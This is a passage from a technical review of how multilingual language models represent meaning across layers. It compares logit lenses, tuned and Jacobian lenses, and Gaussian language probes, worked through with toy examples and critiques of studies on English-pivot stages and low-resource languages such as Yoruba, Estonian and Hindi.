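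Yoruba's 26% on the probe suggests that it never reaches the shared stage, but the probe only tests whether Yoruba sentences encode the type of thing along the same directions as English ones. SVCCA, a more permissive measure, searches for any directions along which paired English and Yoruba vectors vary together, and subtracts the score for randomly paired sentences. By this measure, Yoruba is about as close to English as Danish is. The hidden states for Yoruba therefore encode some of the same differences between sentences as those for English, but along different directions. Those differences may not be very meaningful, because every language used the same templates and many names keep their spelling in translation.

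Said and Shock also propose a "regional semantic hub" for African languages. In each language, they subtracted the average vector for sentences about Western things from the average for sentences about African things, which gave a direction representing the contrast between Africa and the West. At layer 19, the directions for different African languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.746 with one another, but only 0.345 with those for Danish, Finnish and Quechua. The similarity also held across language families at five of the twelve layers measured.

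Said and Shock use "hub" to mean only this closer alignment on one contrast, and they don't claim that African languages share a general semantic space. The finding raises the possibility that Yoruba shares representations with Igbo or Swahili that it doesn't share with English. A probe trained on English would miss such a stage. But a single system translated all the sentences, which could have made the African versions alike. The pattern was also much weaker in Aya Expanse, where they tested fewer languages. They didn't decode any words, so their results can't show which language the middle layers resemble.

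### Three explanations of an empty readout

When the logit lens finds no correct word in any language, the concept may be absent from the model's hidden states, or it may be present in a form the lens can't decode. It may also be spread over several token positions when the lens reads only one.

Comprehension tests make it plausible that some inputs reach no shared stage. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) compares comprehension in English and 16 other languages and finds that the gap generally widens for languages with fewer resources. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) attributes most of the difference in reasoning performance between languages to failures to understand the question, especially in low-resource languages. The difference largely disappeared once the models had a question they understood. But a model would fail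 in the same way if it represented the meaning in a form its later layers couldn't use.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, found that EuroLLM-1.7B mostly failed to translate single words from or into Swahili or Welsh, neither of which is among its listed training languages. It did well with Cantonese, which isn't listed either, probably because Cantonese resembles Mandarin.

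They then used activation patching to give the model a concept directly. While it was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, they inserted hidden states averaged from prompts about a mill in other languages, and the model could then write "moulin", the French for "mill". After such replacements, the input language mattered much less, although results for Swahili varied more than those for other languages. The later layers could evidently use a concept even when the surrounding prompt was in Swahili. EuroLLM's difficulty with Swahili therefore seems to lie mainly in mapping the word to the shared concept.

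The evidence that concepts are present but undecodable is mostly indirect. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) notes that when the logit lens does poorly at a layer, the answer may still be recoverable from that layer in another way. BLOOM is a known case, since the hidden states in its middle layers are shared but undecodable. For Indian languages, *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) reports logit-lens accuracy below 0.02 in the first 16 layers for most of the ten languages tested. A lens trained for these languages reached 0.03 to 0.06 in layers 5 to 20. The trained lens therefore recovered some information that the standard one missed, but it still failed on more than 90% of items.

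A concept could be spread across several token positions because the model has to assemble words from their tokens. According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a representation of the whole word emerges at its last token. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process for English words in Llama 2 7B. In layer 1, attention carries information from the earlier tokens to the last one, and the feed-forward component combines it with the information already there. Other models take up to ten layers. This assembly might fail for a rare Yoruba word, so that each position holds only a fragment and none holds the concept.

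Fragmentation can't be the whole story, though. Said and Shock averaged over all positions, which should recover at least some of what is spread out, and Yoruba still scored at chance. Amharic did much better, although tokenizers tend to split it into far more pieces. (The available counts are for GPT-5's tokenizer, and Gemma's may differ.)

The lens usually reads the last position of the prompt, but the model may have understood a word without passing its meaning on to that position. *Language Defaults Before Content* tested this position with Belebele questions that a small Gemma model answered correctly in one language but usually not in another. Replacing the hidden state there with the one from the successful language raised accuracy from 10% to 87%, while using one from a different question left accuracy near chance. The failing runs therefore lacked the answer at that position, but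 the paper warns that other positions may hold information that this test misses.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

No single test distinguishes all three explanations, but a combination could. Suppose that a Yoruba word produces an empty readout at its last token:

| Test | Concept absent | Present but not decodable | Spread over positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to translate the word into English | Fails | May succeed | May succeed |
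| Train a probe on Yoruba words, using only the last token | Fails | Succeeds | Mostly fails |
| Train the same probe on all the word's tokens | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Copy hidden states into a prompt in another language | Never transfers the concept | One position may be enough | Several positions are needed |

The probes need careful controls because a powerful probe can learn the task on its own, for instance by memorising which Yoruba words name animals, even if the model doesn't encode that information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes control tasks that measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Researchers should also test the probe on words it hasn't seen, and check that it does better in the middle layers than on the token vectors at the input. Otherwise it may only be recognising spellings. For the assembly problem,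 researchers could use Busigin and Pinter's probe, which detects from early layers whether a model has put a word together. It separates successes from failures with a score of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but it would need testing on languages other than English.

Few studies have applied the logit lens directly to very low-resource input. Lim and colleagues decoded answers in 122 languages but reported mostly averages, so adding a separate curve for each language would take little extra work. *MEXA* uses Bible verses in 1,401 combinations of language and script, but it doesn't decode words.

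A simple start would be to divide the Yoruba words by whether the model can translate them into English, a split that would also help with the Estonian repetition words. If the model translates a word correctly and reliably, and can't be copying the answer, it must have represented the meaning somewhere. An empty readout for that word when the output language is French would then mean that the lens had missed the meaning. Only words that the model can't translate into any language it writes well are good candidates for a missing concept.

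## How tuned lenses change the picture

When the logit lens finds nothing in a middle layer, the reason may only be that the layer's hidden states don't match the form the unembedding matrix expects. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced the tuned lens, which learns how to convert each layer's hidden states into that form. It decodes middle layers better than the logit lens does, but its training can also remove the evidence that a model passes through English.

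### A learned correction for each layer

Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, the state after the last layer L is the state after layer j plus all the later updates:

h^(L) = h^(j) + f_(j+1) + … + f_L

The logit lens in effect sets these later updates to zero. This can distort its output when the updates don't average to zero, because they then push hidden states in a consistent direction that the model relies on. The tuned lens therefore adds a learned constant vector b_j to replace the missing push.

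Hidden states also drift, in that the directions that carry information change from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues measured this in a model called Pythia 12B by comparing how the dimensions of its hidden states vary together at each layer. Two dimensions with very large variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. Even without them, layers became less alike the further apart they were. To correct for drift, the tuned lens multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix A_j. The full formula is:

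p_j = softmax(W_U · norm(A_j h + b_j))

Multiplying the hidden state by the matrix A_j and adding the constant b_j is called an affine map. If A_j leaves the hidden state unchanged and b_j is zero, the formula gives the logit lens. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each A_j has about 16.8 million entries.

To fit these entries, researchers run the unchanged model on ordinary text and adjust A_j and b_j to bring the lens's probabilities closer to the model's final ones. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over all tokens t:

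KL(p_final ‖ p_j) = Σ p_final(t) · log [ p_final(t) / p_j(t) ]

The divergence is large when the lens gives low probability to tokens that the model gives high probability. The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

The correction can be large. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average distribution over tokens differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. So the logit lens systematically favours some tokens, while the tuned lens had a much smaller bias. If many of the favoured tokens were English, the logit lens would overstate English. But a general preference for English tokens wouldn't explain why the logit lens so often ranks the correct English translation first.

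The tuned lens also worked on BLOOM, the multilingual model whose middle layers Wu and colleagues could not decode into any clear language. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens often returned BLOOM's input token, while a tuned lens predicted the next token far better. But they trained BLOOM's lens on the Pile, a mostly English collection of text, so its output is weak evidence of which language BLOOM's middle layers resemble.

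They also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of a small Pythia model, they found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed each one from the hidden states and let the model continue. The effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that strongly affected the lens also affected the model. But even the directions that barely affected the lens had some effect on the model. A tuned lens can therefore miss information that later layers use, possibly including an English-like component.

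### How training can erase an English stage

Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens for their Llama 2 experiments. If a model passes through English before producing Estonian, the lens is trained to turn the English-like state into the Estonian output. They argue that this would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

A two-dimensional example shows how. Let the English word's vector be (1, 0), the Estonian word's vector (0, 1) and the hidden state (2, 0.5), and leave out the normalisation. The logit lens gives the English word a score of 2 and the Estonian word a score of 0.5, so the probability of English is:

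e² / (e² + e^0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 82%

Suppose the later layers turn this state into an output that is 82% Estonian. The logit lens then has a KL divergence of about 1.37 bits from the model's output. A matrix that swaps the two axes turns (2, 0.5) into (0.5, 2), which decodes as 82% Estonian and reduces the divergence to zero, so training the tuned lens would favour the swap. The logit lens would then decode the hidden state as mostly English, while the tuned lens would decode the same state as mostly Estonian.

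The swap could also be the right correction. If drift had made this layer store Estonian words along the axis that the last layer uses for English, the logit lens's 82% would be wrong. The divergence is zero in both cases, so a good fit doesn't show whether the lens has corrected for drift or erased an English stage.

Results over many words help to separate the two. Drift alone should make the logit lens decode to arbitrary tokens, so it would be unlikely to produce "book" before "raamat", "spoon" before "lusikas", and the correct English word for dozens of other concepts. When the logit lens gives the correct English translation and a tuned lens gives the Estonian word, the tuned lens has therefore probably performed some of the later layers' computation. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) likewise cites other researchers' observation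 that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate representations.

Tuned lenses can still show predictions that differ from the final output. Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. In BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy fell to chance by the last layer, but the tuned lens recovered more accurate answers from an earlier layer. The lens probably doesn't reproduce the drop because it uses one affine map per layer for all text, which can learn only patterns common in the training text, and misleading examples are rare in ordinary text. If models have an English-like state before an Estonian word, however, that state would occur throughout Estonian text, so a lens trained on Estonian could easily learn to convert it into a prediction of the Estonian word.

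Training a tuned lens on Estonian makes it favor Estonian words. If English words still ranked first, they would therefore be stronger evidence of an English-like stage than the logit lens provides. Their disappearance would be only weak evidence against such a stage, because the training alone could explain it.

### A lens trained on Indian languages

*Indic-TunedLens*, from February 2026, is the most extensive attempt to build a tuned lens for Indian languages. For each layer of Sarvam-1, a 28-layer model designed for these languages, it learns one affine map that all the languages share. The training text covers eleven languages: Bengali, English, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu.

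The published row counts for this text are uneven, although the paper describes it as balanced. Nepali has 91 million of the 174 million rows, English and Hindi have about 17 million each, and Punjabi has 1.7 million. If training sampled rows in proportion to these counts, more than half of the rows it used were Nepali.

The test used a translated version of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 215 to 277 questions in each of the languages except Punjabi. The paper calls its measure accuracy, but it does not score the answers to the questions. It is the share of token positions at which the lens's top token matches the top token of the model's last layer:

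| Layers | Logit lens | Indic-TunedLens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.02 for most Indian languages | 0.13 for English, 0.11 for Telugu, 0.10 for Gujarati |
| 5–15 | below 0.02 for most Indian languages | 0.03–0.06 for Indian languages |
| 16–20 | still low; rises substantially only after layer 20 | 0.03–0.06 for Indian languages |

The trained lens also ranked the model's final token slightly higher on average. In the middle layers, its average ranks were mostly between 3.9 and 4.7, compared with 4 to 5 for the logit lens. Averages this close to the top are hard to reconcile with agreement below 2%, unless they cover only positions where the token was among the top few.

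The paper concludes that the logit lens fails on Indian languages because it projects hidden states badly, and that meaningful information is available from the first layer. The tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens is evidence of a projection problem, but it is weaker than it seems, because improvement is measured by agreement with the last layer, which is close to what the tuned lens was trained to achieve. A lens that erased an English stage would score higher on this measure than one that preserved it.

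The high score at layer 1 is also doubtful evidence of meaning. The hidden state at that layer contains little beyond the identity of the current token, but an affine map can still learn which tokens usually follow it, such as the second half of a common word. This alone could produce agreement of around 10%. A table of the most frequent next token for each token would show how much of the score is possible without a lens.

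The fall from 0.11 or 0.10 at layer 1 to 0.06 or less in the middle layers also needs explaining, because Belrose and colleagues found that predictions tend to improve steadily with depth, and Pettyjohn and colleagues found early layers the hardest to fit. The middle-layer maps in *Indic-TunedLens* may be poorly trained.

Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that the tuned lens scores 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the logit lens for Gujarati in layers 1 to 10. Since the tuned lens scores 0.10 at layer 1, the logit lens would have to score at least 0.06 there, which is three times the upper limit the paper gives for most Indian languages.

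Even if all the figures are right, they can't show whether Sarvam-1 passes through English. When the lens's top token matches the Hindi token the model finally produces, it is Hindi by definition. Any evidence of a pivot would be in the 94% to 97% of middle-layer positions where the two tokens differ, and the paper does not count the lens's top tokens there by language. They could be English translations of the final word, words in other Indian languages, or unrelated fragments.

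The paper compares its new lens, trained on Indian languages, with a standard tuned lens on only one example, a Hindi question about monopolies. The standard lens, developed for English-centric models, gave erratic results that leaned towards English tokens, while the new lens increasingly gave meaningful Hindi ones. The paper attributes the English tokens to poor alignment between the standard lens and Indian languages, but they might also reflect an English-like stage in the model's processing, which the new lens had learned to convert into Hindi. The main test compares the new lens only with the logit lens, so it can't show whether the improvement comes from training on Indian languages or from training a lens at all.

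The choice of model further limits the conclusions. Because Sarvam-1 focuses on Indian languages, its middle layers may contain less English than Llama 2's, whichever lens researchers use. The paper lists every tested language among those the model was optimised for, so the results provide little evidence about languages a model was barely trained on.

### The logit lens's drop at the last layer

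In *Indic-TunedLens*, the logit lens's agreement peaks at layer 27 and then falls sharply at the last layer. It should be 100% there in every language, because no updates are left to skip after the last layer, so the logit lens performs exactly the calculation that the model uses to choose its output.

The paper doesn't explain the drop. One possible cause is that the code applied the final normalisation twice. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) notes that recent versions of the widely used transformers library return the last hidden state already normalised. A logit lens that normalises it again would distort the results for that layer only.

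The distortion can change which token comes first, because the normalisation multiplies each dimension by its own learned weight. Suppose that the weights are 3 and 1, and the hidden state is (1, 4). Applying them once gives (3, 4), so a token along the second axis scores highest. Applying them twice gives (9, 4), and a token along the first axis wins. (The normalisation also rescales the whole vector, but this doesn't affect the order.)

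If this was the cause, the comparison in the earlier layers would still be valid. But if the code compared the lens with the wrong target, such as the prediction for a neighbouring position, the scores in every layer would be unreliable. The published results don't show which explanation is correct. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* avoids the problem by checking in every run that the last-layer lens reproduces the model's output. The same check would show whether the *Indic-TunedLens* figures are reliable.

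### The choice of training text

The language of the text used to fit a lens can determine which language it decodes. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK. A lens fitted on English text decoded the hidden state at layer 26 as "London", and one fitted on Chinese text decoded the same state as "伦敦" (London).

Most of their lenses were Jacobian lenses, a method introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian lens replaces the tuned lens's affine map with a matrix J_j, which records how a small change to a hidden state at layer j affects the last layer's hidden states at the same and later positions, averaged over many texts:

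p_j = softmax(W_U · norm(J_j h))

He and colleagues also tested ridge translators, which are closer to the tuned lens. They fitted most lenses on 100 texts each and compared their top tokens on 80 or 90 prompts. The ranges cover the four layers they tested in each model:

| Model | Lenses compared | Prompts with different top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | Jacobian, English and Chinese | 64–100% |
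| Ministral-3-8B | Jacobian, two fits in the same language | 1–10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Jacobian, English and Chinese | 51–80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Jacobian, English and German | 27–87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Ridge, English and Chinese | 24–94% |

Two different top tokens can be in the same language, so He and colleagues also counted tokens by script. On 39 of the 80 Chinese-comparison prompts in Qwen, the English-fitted lens gave mostly Latin-script tokens across the layers, while the Chinese-fitted lens gave mostly Chinese ones. This split was less common when they fitted each lens on a larger set of 300 texts, so some of it may come from using too little text.

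The two lenses often decoded the same concept even when they produced different words. He and colleagues broke each token's row of the unembedding matrix into features shared with other tokens. When the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses had different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both in 44% of Qwen cases and about 60% of Ministral cases. This fits the view that middle layers hold concepts that aren't words in any one language. The experiments cover only high-resource languages, but the problem could be worse for a language such as Yoruba, which most training collections barely include.

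The two-dimensional example shows how the choice of training text matters for a tuned lens. If the lens is trained on English text, the model's final output is almost always English, so the lens doesn't learn to turn English into Estonian, and the state (2, 0.5) can still decode as English. But training may add a constant b_j that shifts states towards English. If b_j is (1.5, 0), a state of (0.5, 1), which the logit lens decodes as 62% Estonian, becomes (2, 1) and decodes as 73% English. A lens trained on English could therefore create the appearance of an English stage.

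With Estonian text, the lens can erase the English stage without swapping the axes. A constant b_j of (−1.5, 1.5) turns (2, 0.5) into (0.5, 2), lowering the score of every English word and raising the score of every Estonian one.

A lens trained on balanced text can also erase an English stage. A constant push towards Estonian would ruin its predictions on English text, but the lens can use information in the hidden states about the output language. Suppose that a third coordinate is 1 when the output will be Estonian and 0 when it will be English. The matrix A_j can subtract 1.5 times this coordinate from the English score and add the same amount to the Estonian score. This doesn't change how English text decodes, but (2, 0.5, 1) now decodes as 82% Estonian. Bayazit and colleagues, who trained tuned lenses on balanced text in 27 languages, suspect that their lenses partly erased an English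 stage.

A Jacobian lens isn't fitted to match the next token, so fitting it doesn't directly reward erasure. But it measures the effects of the later layers, including any conversion they perform. Suppose those layers swap the axes on Estonian text and leave them alone on English text. A Jacobian lens fitted on Estonian text then decodes (2, 0.5) as Estonian, while one fitted on English text decodes it as English. A lens fitted on equal amounts of Estonian and English text averages the two matrices and gives each language 50%, whatever the hidden state is.

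The logit lens avoids this dependence because it has no training text, but it can't correct for drift.

### Holding out the language under study

A tuned lens is most likely to preserve evidence of a pivot if its training text excludes the language under study. A lens used to study Estonian, for example, can learn to correct for drift from text in other languages, without being directly rewarded for producing Estonian words. *Indic-TunedLens* included Punjabi in training but not in the test. The paper presents this as a way to assess transfer to unseen languages, but that would require a language that appears only in the test.

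The smallest Llama 2 would be a good model for such an experiment, because the logit lens already gives English words before Estonian ones when it translates into Estonian. Researchers could train three tuned lenses on equal amounts of text. One would use only English, another a balanced mix of languages without Estonian, and the last the same mix with Estonian added. They would then decode the same hidden states with all three and see which language's correct word ranks first in the middle layers:

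| English only | Mix without Estonian | Mix with Estonian | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | The model has an English-like stage that survives training against it |
| English | English | Estonian | Training on Estonian erased the stage |
| English | Estonian | Estonian | The English-only lens added English, or the other languages taught the lens to remove it |
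| Estonian | Estonian | Estonian | The logit lens's English reading was an error |

A lens trained on the mix without Estonian could still learn to give English words lower probability whenever the output is in another language. It might also learn something close to Estonian from Finnish, so the researchers should leave Finnish out as well. If English disappeared only after they added the other languages, they could add them one at a time to see which caused the change.

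They should also train each lens several times. For the small model GPT-2, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a much simpler map, with a sixth as many adjustable weights as a full matrix. Its KL divergence at the last layer was within 7% of the full map's, although the full map was not close to any map of the simpler kind. Very different maps can therefore fit the training text about equally well, and they may disagree on a language that the text doesn't include. A difference between the three lenses would mean little unless it were larger than the differences between repeated fits. He and colleagues made this comparison for Ministral.

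Another check is to add a known amount of English to a hidden state and see how the lens decodes it. In the two-dimensional example, adding (1, 0) raises the English score by 1 under the logit lens. Under the lens that swaps the axes, it raises the Estonian score instead, which reveals the swap. A lens that only shifts all the scores towards Estonian would pass this check, because the English score would still rise by 1. Researchers could detect such a shift by looking at unrelated words. When the answer is "book", a general shift also raises the scores of the Estonian words for "spoon" and "river", whereas a hidden state that resembled the Estonian answer should mainly raise the score of "raamat", the Estonian word for "book".

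A tuned lens trained on Estonian also learns to reproduce Llama 2's mistakes, so this experiment too needs separate results for the words the model translates correctly. A small model may translate too few Yoruba or Telugu words correctly, so the same experiment in those languages would need a model that can write them but was trained on little text in them.

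## Whether different probes agree

The logit lens and the tuned lens can decode the same hidden state into different languages, and neither lens shows which reading is right. Bayazit and colleagues compared them with a third method, which compares a hidden state with those the model produces for text in each language, without decoding words. They tested up to 12 models and 27 languages and found that the methods often disagree. The logit lens gives English far more weight than the other two.

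### The Gaussian probe

The third method comes from Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They wanted a test that doesn't depend on the unembedding matrix. Their probe treats each layer separately:

1. Run sentences in each language through the model and collect the layer's hidden states.
2. Find the directions in which these hidden states vary most, and keep just enough of them to account for 98% of the total variance. This step is called principal component analysis (PCA).
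3. For each language, calculate the average of its hidden states and how widely they spread around it. The average and the spread define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
4. For a new hidden state, calculate the density of each language's distribution at that point, and divide it by the total over all the languages.

If z is the new hidden state after PCA, and μ and Σ are a language's average and spread, the probability of language ℓ is:

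q(ℓ) = N(z; μ_ℓ, Σ_ℓ) / Σ_k N(z; μ_k, Σ_k)

Suppose PCA keeps a single dimension, in which Hindi states average 2, English states 0 and French states −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. For a new state at 1.5, the densities are proportional to 0.882, 0.325 and 0.002. The probe therefore assigns a probability of 73% to Hindi and 27% to English.

Bayazit and colleagues fitted their version on at most 100 sentences per language and tested it on other text.

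### Dominance, pivot rate and agreement

All three probes end in a distribution over candidate languages, so the same measures apply to each. Dominance is the highest probability in that distribution. The pivot rate is the share of prompts for which the top language isn't the language of the task. Agreement is the share of prompts for which two probes have the same top language. Here is an invented result for one Hindi prompt at one layer:

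| Probe | Hindi | English | French | Dominance | Counts as a pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Gaussian probe | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.73 | No |

When two probes give different languages for the same prompt, at least one of them has given a language other than the prompt's, which counts as a pivot. If two probes agreed on only 20% of prompts, their pivot rates would therefore add up to at least 80%.

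A pivot in this sense is only a mismatch of labels, so if a probe mistakes Marathi for Hindi because both use the Devanagari script, that counts as a pivot to Hindi.

### More English from the logit lens

Bayazit and colleagues first used only the logit lens, on tasks with known answers. The largest task was translation among nine languages other than English, with 16,146 prompts. Llama 2 often assigned a fairly high probability to the English word through many layers. The English signal was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, a multilingual model from a Swiss research initiative. This order matches the models' accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions in many languages.

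They then compared all three probes on 882 of these exam questions, in ten languages other than English. For the lenses, they generated short continuations from the middle layers, starting midway through each question, and used an automatic classifier to identify their language. The logit lens gave English much more weight here than in the translation task, possibly in part because any English word counted, whereas the translation task counted only the correct one. The classifier may also mislabel short fragments or romanised Hindi as English.

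The tuned lens and the Gaussian probe both favoured the language of the question. The Gaussian probe and the logit lens differed most in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In the third quarter of that model's layers, the logit lens still showed a lot of English, while the Gaussian probe already favoured the question's language.

The tuned lens and the Gaussian probe shouldn't outweigh the third probe just because they agree, since both could miss an English stage. The tuned lens may have learned to erase it. The Gaussian probe has a similar bias for a different reason, because researchers fit its Hindi distribution to the hidden states that Hindi text produces at that layer. If those states moved towards English in the middle layers, the Hindi distribution would move with them.

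The Gaussian probe did find some English, and its results varied by model:

| Model | INCLUDE accuracy | English in translation (logit lens) | Pivots on exam questions (Gaussian probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.7% | Strongest | To English and to other languages |
| Aya-23 8B | 40.1% | Weaker | A marked but temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Apertus 8B | 53.1% | Weakest | Almost all to languages other than English |

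Because the probe is biased towards the input language, the temporary rise in Aya-23 is some evidence that hidden states for other languages become English-like in a few of the model's layers. The pivots in Apertus are harder to interpret. On average the probe favoured the question's language in the late layers, but on individual prompts another language could still score higher.

The choice of model and probe mattered much more than the subject of the text. The curves kept roughly the same shape for science, social science and humanities questions. Increasing the number of candidate languages from 9 to 21 lowered dominance and raised the pivot rate.

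Like the repetition and cloze tasks, these exam questions can't separate the effects of the input and output languages. Running the Gaussian probe on translation prompts too could separate them.

### Training checkpoints and instruction tuning

Bayazit and colleagues compared the Gaussian probe with decoding on sentences in 21 languages, using ten checkpoints each of Apertus and OLMo-2, a mainly English model. The checkpoints ranged from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. Agreement stayed low throughout in both models, which suggests that the disagreement is not a sign of unfinished training.

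In OLMo-2, the Gaussian probe had high dominance from the first checkpoint and seldom made a confident pivot (one with a probability of at least 0.6). Decoding took the first 20–30% of training to reach stable dominance, and its confident pivots slowly became more common. So the model's hidden states were easy to sort by language early on, while the words decoded from them were often still in another language.

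In Apertus, the results of both probes changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of the way through training. Dominance in the late layers then reached about 0.9, yet agreement was even lower than in OLMo-2. The dominant language must therefore often have differed between the probes, so high dominance is weak evidence that a probe is right.

The two probes agreed less in Apertus than their similar average probabilities on the exam questions might suggest. The texts were different, but probes with similar averages can also rank different languages first on individual prompts. If a probe gives Hindi 0.45 and Marathi 0.50 on a Hindi prompt, that prompt adds a high value to Hindi's average even though Marathi is the top language.

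Bayazit and colleagues found little systematic change from instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model had similar language probabilities and pivot rates, and they differed much less than training checkpoints did. The researchers had expected more English after instruction tuning, because instruction data is often less multilingual than the original training text.

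### How a state can be both Hindi-like and English-like

A hidden state can lie among Hindi states and still decode to English, because the two probes depend on different parts of it. For example, a state might be (2, 0.5, 1.5), where the English word's vector is (1, 0, 0) and the Hindi word's vector is (0, 1, 0). The logit lens gives the English word a probability of 82%, the same as for (2, 0.5) in the earlier example, because neither word's vector has a component along the third axis.

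Now suppose that English and Hindi text produce the same range of values in the first two coordinates, as they might if the model had an English-like stage. They differ only in the third, where Hindi states average 2 and English states average 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The Gaussian probe then has to rely on the third coordinate. The same state has a value of 1.5 there, so the probe gives it a 73% probability of being Hindi.

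Both results describe the state correctly. The logit lens identifies the word whose vector best matches the state, and the Gaussian probe identifies the language whose text usually produces such states. Neither result establishes which language the model "works in". The Gaussian probe could identify Hindi even if the model had converted every Hindi word into an English one, as long as the state still encoded the input language.

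Real models do seem to keep a record of the input language. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, a simple classifier identified about 200 languages from the hidden states of a small Llama 3.2 model, with an F1 score between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer, including the middle ones. A model could use this record to return to Hindi at the end, whether its middle layers work with English words or with concepts.

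The logit lens may favour English because of a bias in the unembedding matrix. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) suggests that the matrix is biased towards English because English dominates the training text, so even a language-neutral state would decode to English. This remains a hypothesis, and a general bias would not by itself produce the correct English translation.

Two methods can agree much better when both concern the model's next word. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, the logit lens and activation patching were applied to the same prompts, and both showed the English and Latin-script default starting at about layer 16.

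### Balanced scores in mGPT and BLOOM

Shani and Basirat used their probe to test whether one language dominates the middle layers. They ran 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages through a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM and mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. For each language, they averaged the probability that the probe gave it when the text was in one of the other eight. (They call this average a dominance score, but it isn't the same as Bayazit and colleagues' dominance.)

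In the middle layers, most languages, including English, scored about 0.1. Shani and Basirat take this to mean that each language dominates only about 10% of the other languages' tokens. They conclude that the models form shared representations rather than translating into a single dominant language.

However, a probe that couldn't tell the nine languages apart would give each of them 1/9, or 0.11. Each token's probabilities add up to one, so the scores can also be used to calculate how much probability the correct language received. In layer 10 of BLOOM, the nine scores sum to 0.90, so the correct language received 1 − (8/9 × 0.90) = 0.20 on average. The balanced scores are evidence against a stage in which every language looks like English to this probe, but they are too close to what guessing would produce to be evidence that languages have little influence on one another.

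The PCA step may be responsible. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined the probe in 21 models. In many of them, one or two directions held nearly all the variance in some middle layers, so PCA needed only two dimensions to keep 98% of it. At the layer where BLOOM-1.7B appeared to mix languages most, PCA kept two of its 2,048 dimensions.

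They then trained classifiers to identify the language from either the dimensions that PCA kept or those it discarded. In the affected layers, classifiers using the kept dimensions did no better than chance, while those using the discarded dimensions were 96–99% accurate. Languages can therefore appear to mix because the probe discards the information that separates them.

The Gaussian probe can also miss sharing between languages. In XGLM-4.5B, another multilingual model, PCA kept 1,702 dimensions and the probe detected almost no mixing. A measure based on each hidden state's five nearest neighbours showed slightly more mixing in XGLM-4.5B than in BLOOM-7.1B. Across the 21 models, this neighbour measure also best predicted how well skills learned in English carried over to other languages.

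Bayazit and colleagues used the same 98% threshold. In Llama 2 and Aya-23, the Gaussian probe's dominance fell sharply in the early layers and later recovered. They interpret the drop as languages mixing, but it could also mean that PCA discarded the language information in those layers. This is only a possibility, because Holmström and colleagues did not test Llama 2, Aya-23, Apertus or OLMo-2. Publishing the number of dimensions PCA kept at each layer would show how serious the problem is.

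Shani and Basirat also found that, in mGPT's middle layers, the probe assigned between 15% and 35% of the words in every other language to Hindi, but at most 5% to English. They suggest that Devanagari punctuation or the way tokenizers split Hindi might be the cause.

Another possibility is that Hindi's hidden states are more spread out. Suppose two languages have the same average, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 3. At a distance of 3 from the average, the wider distribution has about 18 times the density of the narrower one. A probe would therefore assign unusual words from all the other languages to a widely spread language, even if the model processed none of those words through it. The same effect could produce some of the pivots to other languages in Apertus.

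The words most strongly assigned to another language also give little evidence of translation. When the other language was at least ten times as probable as the correct one, the words were mostly punctuation marks and names. Between English and French, the nouns in this group were mainly related words such as "decade" and "décennie", or loanwords such as "club".

### Results for Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Icelandic

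Bayazit and colleagues leave out very low-resource languages, so their results include nothing on Estonian, Telugu, Yoruba or Amharic. Most of their models have seven to nine billion parameters, and the disagreement might be different in larger ones. The closest they come to the question of scarce training text is with four languages:

| Language | Bayazit and colleagues | Shani and Basirat |
|---|---|---|
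| Hindi | Separate curves for repetition, cloze and translation; otherwise pooled | Separate scores |
| Icelandic | Pooled with other languages | Separate scores |
| Marathi and Urdu | Pooled with other languages | Not tested |

The separate Hindi curves come from decoding with the logit lens. As in the general pattern, the language signal is weak in the early layers and clearest in the later ones. The curves for Aya-23 and Llama 3.1 have limited relevance to low-resource languages because both models support Hindi. Llama 2's curves are more relevant because it was trained on much less Hindi text.

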